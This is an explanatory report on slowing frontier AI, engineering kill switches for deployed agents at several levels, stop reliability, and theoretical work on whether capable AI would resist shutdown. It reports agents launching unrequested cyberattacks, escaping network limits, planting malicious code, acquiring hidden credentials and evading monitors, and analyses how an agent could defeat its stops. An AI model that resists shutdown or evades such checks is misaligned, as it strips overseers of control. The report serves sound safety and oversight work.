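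Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are large, and he thinks AI can be built safely. Altman and Brockman come closer to accepting a prohibition, at least in principle. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that they would rather not build superintelligence at all than give up humanity's control over its own future.

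### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2023 Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei and Altman did not sign. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from such weak ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

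By July 2026, people inside the companies were calling for preparations to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Signing it did not imply much agreement. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

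Amodei went further in September. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. On 29 September the developers reached an accord with the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang among the signatories, and describes it as voluntary and largely about measures such as safety audits.

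A voluntary accord leaves the payoffs in the table largely unchanged, because a firm that breaks it faces no penalty. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei therefore called for legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block unsafe models. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further, and perhaps wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop a stronger one. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before each new threshold. Altman and Brockman wanted common standards so that cautious developers would not fall behind.

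### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, according to an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026). He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but the makers of many small custom models cannot. His objection is strong if the rules cover small models and much weaker if they cover only the most advanced ones. Exempting small models also has a drawback, because safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

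Others make the opposite complaint, that the rules would be too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. Case-by-case review might therefore let companies continue dangerous work with official approval.

The developers' self-interest doesn't make their warnings false, and postponing a model is a sacrifice. But a company's lobbying is a better test of what it wants from the law. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay, but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei has promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the bill the essay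 describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

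## How is a deployed AI system switched off today?

Most proposals for slowing AI concern models that nobody has built yet, and stopping a deployed model is a separate problem. A hosted model runs on computers owned by its developer or a cloud company, and customers reach it over the internet, so several organizations each control some of the means of stopping it.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes stops at several levels, from the software that lets an agent act down to the hardware that runs it. Whoever has technical control at a level can carry out a stop there, even if another company developed or owns the AI. Stops at each level can be narrow or broad, and broader ones tend to cause more disruption. For example, a network engineer can block a single address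 or cut the connections between many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

Suppose Ledger, the imaginary office system, now pays its company's suppliers without waiting for a person's approval. Its agent program runs on the company's computers and calls a model that a developer hosts elsewhere. One morning Ledger starts sending money to the wrong accounts. The times in the table are rough, assume that staff have prepared, and are counted from when somebody gives the order.

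| Level | Who can stop it | How fast | What else stops | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's process | The company | Seconds | Little | Nothing is running or restarting |
| Accounts and access | The company, its bank | Seconds to minutes | Anything that shares the login | Old logins fail |
| Model service | The developer or cloud company | Under a minute to hours | One customer's work, or everyone's | The service refuses requests |
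| Network | The company, internet providers | Seconds at one firewall, far longer across many providers | Other traffic on the same links | No traffic by any route |
| Chips | The data-centre operator | Minutes, once somebody finds the right ones | Other customers' jobs | The machines are idle |
| Data centre | Its operator; the utility, for grid power | Minutes to hours | Everything in the building | Main and backup power are both off |

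### The agent and its access

The most immediate thing to switch off is the agent's process, the running program that sends requests to the model and carries out the steps it returns. An operator can send Ledger a message asking it to finish, which is a cooperative stop, or tell the operating system to end the process, which is an enforced stop.

Businesses often set important programs to restart after a crash, so ending a program's process once may not keep it off. The security company CrowdStrike sells an "AI Kill Switch" that ends an agent's process, blocks it from restarting and cuts the agent's access to the company network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*.

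None of this recalls payments the agent has already ordered. Gulf News points out in an opinion article that stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent to another system. Suppose Ledger sent 40 wrong instructions before staff ended its process, and the bank has completed 25 of them. The bank may be able to hold the other 15 if somebody asks in time, but the company will have to pursue the recipients of the 25. If nobody asks, the bank's computers will complete the other 15 too, even with Ledger switched off. Gulf News therefore advises staff to check unfinished transactions and scheduled work before they restart anything.

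The next level is the agent's permission to use other systems. It gets into them with credentials, such as passwords, access keys and logged-in sessions, and revoking these stops new payments even if a copy of the process survives. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. If a financial agent misroutes transactions, TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends blocking all the agent's access to other programs until staff have investigated and restored the last settings known to work.

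Revoking an agent's access requires a complete list of the accounts and credentials it holds. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), notes that agents in testing have already acquired and used some that their operators didn't know about. A more ordinary difficulty is that if Ledger shares a login with the payroll program, revoking that login also stops payroll.

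### The service that runs the model

An agent can't choose its next step without the model, so refusing its requests to the model stops it wherever its process runs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that does this for the company's research. Each research job registers with Control Room and gets an identifier, which it sends with every request to a model. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if somebody has stopped the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the research program itself may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model.

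This is an enforced stop, because it doesn't depend on the job shutting itself down. It takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody turns it off or tampers with it, the default is to refuse every request, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) ("OpenAI deploys an AI 'control room'"). Engineers call this failing closed. It suits research, where an outage delays work, but a hospital might prefer a system that kept working.

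Control Room does not cover the models that customers use. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its public services are more centralized and already have ways to take a deployment offline.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its public models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. The episode is good evidence that a developer can stop a hosted model worldwide on the same day. It also shows how an order to cut off some users can end access for everyone when the developer can't tell them apart. Ledger's case is easier because the developer knows which requests come from the company's account.

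A developer can switch off only the copies of a model that it runs itself. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm that licenses a model, adapts it and runs it on rented machines. The licence restricts what the firm may build, but the developer has no technical means of switching off the resulting system. It also has no technical means of switching off open-weight copies that others run.

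### The network, the chips and the building

The company can cut Ledger's connections at its own firewall. But if it cuts the whole office's connection, staff may lose their own access to the bank, and they will need a telephone to ask the bank to hold the 15 pending payments.

Isolating a data centre from outside is much harder, because one missed network route would leave the system connected. Colgan and colleagues list the parties who would have to act, including the companies that carry traffic between networks, the exchanges where networks meet, and the operators of shared buildings.

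Disconnecting chips is a clumsy way to stop one customer's agent. A large service spreads requests over many machines, so Ledger's next request could go to a different chip while other customers lose the disconnected one. Disconnecting chips makes more sense for a model that runs on a few known machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the links between chips among the controls that data centres could adopt.

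In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

The operator of a data centre can shut down the whole building. A utility can cut only the grid supply, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues make grid disconnection the last step on their ladder of responses because it is the least precise and most costly. The right building is also hard to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible.

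### From the alarm to the stop

Control Room's 35 seconds start when it receives an instruction. Before that, a person or a system has to notice the fault and decide to act. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

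OpenAI now tells responders to pause activity after its most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because responders who are still unsure must stop the activity. But if Ledger sends one wrong payment a minute, a company with the same rule could lose 30 payments before anyone orders a pause.

Detection can take longer still. On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of agents' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the agents' unsanctioned actions, which included an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. One agent had also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used.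 AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what remained.

Feldgoise and colleagues write that before ordering a stop, responders need to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. A company can answer much of this in advance but may still hesitate because, as Michael Vermeer told Hall, shutting down a system hurts the company's competitive position and its operations.

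### The British guidance

On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organizations that build or run autonomous agents. Formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC advises that organizations should always be able to "halt autonomous AI agent activity immediately" (quoted in Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). It adds that, besides stopping the AI process, organizations may also need to restrict the agent's network access and break its link to the model.

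Much of the advice is about limiting what an agent can do, so that there is less to stop. Organizations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, and whether a person will approve each action, watch and intervene, or do neither. They should not rely only on the safeguards built into a model. Each agent should have its own identity so that staff can tell which one to switch off. Its credentials should expire as soon as practicable, and an intermediary program can add them to requests so that the agent never receives them. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people can oversee them.

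*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the NCSC's four levels of network restriction. The first lets the agent reach the whole internet, the second only approved destinations, and the third only the model's service. The fourth allows no outside access, and the model runs inside the same closed environment as the agent. Ledger has to reach both the bank and the model, so the second level is the strictest it could use without an intermediary. With only two approved destinations, staff would at least know which connections to cut.

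"Immediately" is hard to test without a time limit. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organization orders its agents to stop and then checks that they can no longer use any system and are doing nothing. It recommends that the drill also cover agents working as a team, because tests of one agent at a time can miss what several do together. Ledger's owners could have Ledger make payments to a dummy account, order it to stop halfway through, and count the payments that still arrive after the order.

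### How reliable should an emergency stop be?

Refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. Engineers judge such a system by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it doesn't work when needed. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand |
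|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

These bands apply to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year. For functions needed more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. The level a plant needs depends on how often the danger arises and how much harm would follow, so a stop can only be judged adequate for a particular hazard. A stop that fails once in every 50 times it is used might be adequate for an agent that drafts letters but far too unreliable for one that controls a chemical plant.

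An emergency stop is idle most of the time, so a fault can go unnoticed until the next test. If a fault develops once in 50 years on average and staff test the stop every year, the fault will last about six months before they find it. The stop would then be out of order for half a year in every 50, or 1 percent of the time. Monthly tests would reduce that to about 0.08 percent.

This arithmetic suits valves and relays, which fail more or less at random. A software error causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur, and IEC 61508 deals with such errors mainly through requirements for how developers design and check the software. Drills can still provide some evidence. A stop that failed 1 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent drills in a row, so 300 successes are fair evidence that it fails less often. Equally strong evidence for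 a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 successes in a row. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room under different operating conditions, so outsiders have no basis for assigning it to a band.

### Two layers and a shared cause

Adding a second method of stopping the system seems an easy way to lower the chance of failure. Suppose Ledger's company can revoke Ledger's access to the bank or have the developer refuse Ledger's requests, and each method fails 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

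Now suppose that a tenth of each method's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a broken login system that staff need for either. The shared cause occurs 0.1 percent of the time. Each method also fails separately 0.9 percent of the time, so the chance that both fail is approximately

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081

or about 1 in 900. The pair is now almost eleven times more likely to fail. A third method that used the same login system would barely help, because the shared cause alone would still defeat all three once in 1,000 times.

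### When the system can act against its switch

An AI agent that has disabled one stop might go looking for the second, which a broken login system wouldn't do. The chance that both stops fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has*. If the failures are independent, the second stop's chance of failing stays at 1 percent. But if Ledger found a way round the first stop, it may have the skill and access to get past the second. If it succeeded half the time, the chance of a double failure would be 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. Even the 1 percent figure for the first stop is doubtful if it comes from drills in which Ledger never interfered.

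Colgan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people and organizations. A developer may be unwilling or unable to act, an intruder may have compromised the monitoring, or officials may disagree about whether they have lost control. A capable system could cause all of these by deceiving or coercing the people in charge and falsifying what they see. In their example, an agent gives its owners false logs for weeks, so no one has a reason to switch it off.

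Anthropic's tests of its monitoring, which Axios describes, show that monitoring failures can be far from independent. The company tried 40 simulated attacks and gave its monitoring ten chances to catch each. It caught eight every time, 12 at least once but not every time, and 20 never, so it succeeded in at least 23 percent of all attempts. If each check had independently had a 23 percent chance of success, about three attacks would have escaped all ten checks, not 20. Some attacks evidently exploited a blind spot that repeating the same check did little to remove.

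Some faults that make a stop necessary also make the system more likely to interfere with it. This would be the case if Ledger had read a document with hidden instructions to send money to a thief and conceal the transfers. If Ledger misdirects payments only because somebody gave it an outdated list of accounts, it has no reason to interfere, and ordinary drills are a fair guide to how a real stop would go.

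Designers can restore some independence to the stops by keeping them out of the agent's reach and giving them separate credentials, equipment and staff. The NCSC advises separating the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Control Room follows part of this approach, because a research job can't keep itself going by ignoring an order. But it also makes every research job depend on one service, so an intruder who kept that service approving requests without triggering its tamper protection would disable the stop for all of them.

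## Would a more capable system have reason to avoid being switched off?

Ledger, the imaginary office system, might interfere with its own shutdown if it had read a thief's hidden instructions. Some researchers argue that a capable system might do so even without such instructions, because almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. The idea of controlling an intelligent machine through its power supply is older than the field of AI. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Alan Turing, who mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" in a 1951 radio talk.

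The arguments about whether this would work are mostly theoretical. Their conclusions about what a system would do depend on assumptions about what it prefers and believes, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

### Staying on as a means to an end

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system is likely to adopt self-preservation as an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps it achieve another goal. The argument does not require a survival instinct because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain, even a robot that is indifferent between life and death must avoid death if dying would stop it from achieving its objective.

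In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose objective is to fetch the coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will understand that being switched off on the way would make it fail, so it will have a reason to disable its off switch. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He thinks the same applies to curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that Russell's claim covers "more or less" any definite objective, which leaves room for exceptions. An obvious exception is a system whose goal is its own shutdown.

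Instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put in its best-known form in 2012, is the thesis that the same means, such as staying in operation, serve very different goals. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this inference joins two separate claims, that a means is useful for many goals and that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Russell's coffee machine, by contrast, has only one goal, so it has no other goal that would count against disabling the switch.

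Capability matters because a system can resist being switched off only if it knows about its off switch and can interfere with it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays games. MuZero almost certainly doesn't know that people can shut it down, and it couldn't stop them, so its goals don't affect whether they succeed. If an agent understands the switch and can interfere with it, whether it gets switched off depends partly on what it prefers.

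### The shutdown problem

Thornley turned the informal argument into theorems. The shutdown problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues posed in 2015, is to design an agent that meets three requirements:

1. It shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. Otherwise, it pursues its goals competently.

The third requirement rules out an agent that is easy to switch off because it never does anything useful. Thornley uses words such as "want" and "prefer" for agents that act *as if* they had preferences.

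In the setting of the first theorem, the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to make a press less likely, or try to make one more likely. Then either somebody presses the button and the agent shuts down, or nobody does and it carries on. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do next and choosing accordingly.
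- It may care whether somebody presses the button, but it doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind a shift in probability from one to the other.
- Its preferences are consistent, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

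Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to stop the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and to get it pressed if it prefers what happens after a press.

Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 0, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.5 × 10, or 5. If it tampers and reduces the chance of a press to 10 percent, it can expect 0.9 × 10, or 9, minus anything it loses by tampering. The agent will therefore tamper if it would lose less than 4 by doing so. With a loss of 3, it can expect 6 instead of 5, but with a loss of 5, it can expect only 4, so it would leave the button alone.

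### Why indifference and cost may not be enough

The agent would have no reason to tamper with the button if it didn't mind whether the button was pressed, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually mind. For example, an agent that discovers facts might have a short run or a long run, and find between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer within runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long one, it must then prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent about at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to care about the button.

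This result also assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. Thornley's own proposed design would drop that assumption.

The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. An agent that spends time and computing power on the button has less left for its goal. That loss won't be enough to deter a useful agent, which has to be patient enough to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. If the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it will also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent will give up more.

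Developers could also train the agent to dislike tampering, which would break the third of the six assumptions. Thornley doubts that this could provide much assurance. A developer might reward the agent for not blocking the button, but a capable agent could instead hide its behaviour, mislead its operators, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Training against each trick may produce specific aversions but no general one. Even a general aversion might be too weak to stop the agent when it sees an unusually good opportunity. These are reasons not to rely on such training alone, but they don't prove that it would fail.

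### What "most" goals would favour

Thornley's first theorem leaves open which agents prefer to keep running. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) approaches that question by counting possible goals. It uses a standard model, the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function defines the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

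Suppose an agent must eventually settle in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards for them are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and a patient agent would avoid it in the other four. If there were 100 states with different rewards, shutdown would have the highest reward in only 1 percent of the orders.

Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. By "most", they mean that if you take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour keeping options open as oppose it. A shutdown state offers no options because the agent can't leave it. For agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, most reward functions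 therefore favour avoiding shutdown in many environments.

The video game Pac-Man is one of their examples. A player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while one that survives can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are very different from the game's own score.

The theorem is also about power, which Turner and colleagues define as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent in the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. An agent can therefore have more power in this sense by having more options, without controlling anybody.

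The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas most real tasks are only partly observable and even superhuman systems are rarely optimal. The counting treats every shuffle as equally relevant, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to choose good goals. They conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

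Later work tried to extend the results to trained systems. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has a chapter on learned policies. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it has learned one of the many goals compatible with its training. *The Veto Variable* also notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimize reward.

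### A system that is unsure what people want

The coffee machine is certain of its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modelled a robot that wants whatever a human wants but is unsure what that is. In their off-switch game, the robot can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot and the human each receive the action's value to the human if it goes ahead, and zero otherwise.

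Suppose Ledger is considering a change of supplier. It thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the change would be worth +10 to the company and a 10 percent chance that it would be worth −20. If Ledger goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

(0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 20) = 7

If it asks a manager who always knows which case applies, she approves the good change and vetoes the bad one. The expected value is then

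(0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 0) = 9

Ledger gains 2 by leaving the decision to the manager, so it has a reason to keep its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, the robot never loses by waiting for the human's decision, and that it gains if it thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad. The robot can infer from a veto that the action would have been bad.

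But managers make mistakes. Suppose this one gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the change is good or bad. The value of asking becomes

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*

This falls below 7 when *e* is greater than 2/11, or about 18 percent. A manager who tossed a coin would have an error rate of 50 percent, and asking her would be worth only 3.5. Asking is useful because her decision is related to the value of the action. A random power cut also stops the robot, but it gives no information about whether the action was good.

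The error rate that Ledger can tolerate depends on how confident it is.

| Ledger's probability that the change is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a faultless manager | Error rate above which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

If Ledger were completely certain that the change was good, any chance that the manager would mistakenly veto it would give Ledger a reason to bypass the manager. Sometimes it is right for a system to bypass a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

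Their own analysis assumes instead that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot has, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that a robot has less reason to defer when it is too certain about what an irrational human wants.

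A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose useful actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more possible actions. They also mention a limitation of their model, in which the robot can learn only from the human's decision. If there were another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

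### When the system knows something the human doesn't

Ledger's manager knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case. Not running it is worth 0.

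| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for the user's permission and the two can't share what they know. The user should refuse if they have version 1.0, where the average result is −1, and agree if they have version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall expected value is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1.

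The user and assistant do better if the assistant runs older code without asking and waits for permission only when the code is newer. The expected value is then (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 7/4. Under the best plan, the assistant therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the user makes no mistakes and the two have the same goal.

One remedy is for the assistant to tell the user everything it has observed. Garber and colleagues show that it can then always leave the decision to the user without any loss. But giving the user somewhat more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the assistant defer less. This matters for more capable systems, which may know far more about their work than they can explain to a supervisor in the time available.

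### Neth's objections

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that a system's uncertainty about what humans want can guarantee that it will defer to them. The off-switch game relies on the decision-theory principle that free information can't be expected to make a decision worse. This holds for an agent that maximizes expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. But developers might build systems that give extra weight to the worst case, as many people do, and such a system may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Updating beliefs exactly can also take an impractical amount of computation, so real systems will probably only approximate it. A system that knows this can't be certain that it will update correctly.

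Neth's other objection applies even to a system that always values information. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and +90 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. That advantage disappears if the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2 percent. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

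Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer as long as it could then ignore her, but deferring means giving up that option. In Neth's example, if the chance of a misleading answer is 2 percent, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

If Rob's beliefs are accurate, Alice does better on average when it doesn't ask, so in a sense Rob is right not to. But its beliefs may be wrong. Neth points out that the off-switch game was attractive because people find it hard to specify their preferences correctly, and a robot that always deferred would spare them the trouble. If deference depends on the robot's starting beliefs about those preferences, developers have to get the beliefs right, which is probably just as hard. Neth uses Russell's example of a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that was confident enough in the plan would go ahead without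 asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that human error weakens the incentive to defer, so Neth's main contribution is to show how little error it takes and how much depends on the system's confidence. The table for Ledger shows the same thing. Neth's argument refutes the claim that uncertain systems will always defer, but it doesn't show that they would often refuse. Neth does think that misleading signals are common enough to make refusals a substantial possibility.

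### Thorstad's reply

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), Thorstad concludes that each of the arguments needs substantial extra assumptions to show that it would be hard to design a competent agent that stops on request when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe.

He objects that the argument from instrumental convergence covers only one goal at a time. An agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for people's wishes, could conflict with staying on. A catastrophe would also thwart many of the goals an agent might have. Anyone who predicts resistance in such cases has to assume that the agent cares little about people, or that something else it wants outweighs that concern.

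Thorstad accepts Thornley's first theorem as mathematics but thinks it leaves out the effect of a request. His example is his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to dropping it, but prefers dropping it once he has asked. A request could change an agent's behaviour in a similar way, partly because it is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose, as before, that continuing is normally worth 10 to an agent and shutdown is worth 0, and that a disaster is worth −190. If an urgent request convinces the agent that continuing carries a 6 percent chance of disaster, continuing is worth (0.94 × 10) − (0.06 × 190), or −2. The agent now prefers to stop, and under Thornley's theorem it would help bring the shutdown about.

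An agent that values people's wishes also won't be indifferent between obeying an explicit request and defying it, so Thornley's third assumption no longer holds. But both of Thorstad's points apply only if the agent cares about something the request concerns. If the agent gave no weight to the disaster or to people's wishes, the request would not change its preference for continuing.

In his companion paper, Thorstad argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues is little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of those four outcomes would favour a crime, but that doesn't make a crime likely, because people don't get their values by shuffling. AI systems don't either, since they get their values from training.

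He also proposes a thought experiment in which the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has more states than the rest of the environment, so by the same counting argument most optimal agents would go there. If that prediction is right, the danger is easy to fix. It seems more likely that the prediction is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike. Counting states would then be a poor guide to what agents will do, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses the theorem to predict the behaviour of real systems.

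Thorstad makes a similar objection to Krakovna and Kramar's result, which he says treats every goal that fits the training as equally likely. A person who first comes across an unattended albino snake could steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children, but will probably walk away, because people generalize from earlier experience. Thorstad argues that current AI systems do too, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

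Thorstad also draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who doubts that instrumental convergence follows from so few assumptions. As Thorstad reports it, Gallow finds that a superintelligent agent may tend to keep its options open. But taking power from people could close off options, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow also argues that a tendency to preserve options isn't the same as a tendency to make them as secure as possible. On this view, showing that AI systems will seek power in a harmful way requires saying more about what those systems want.

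### The premises still in dispute

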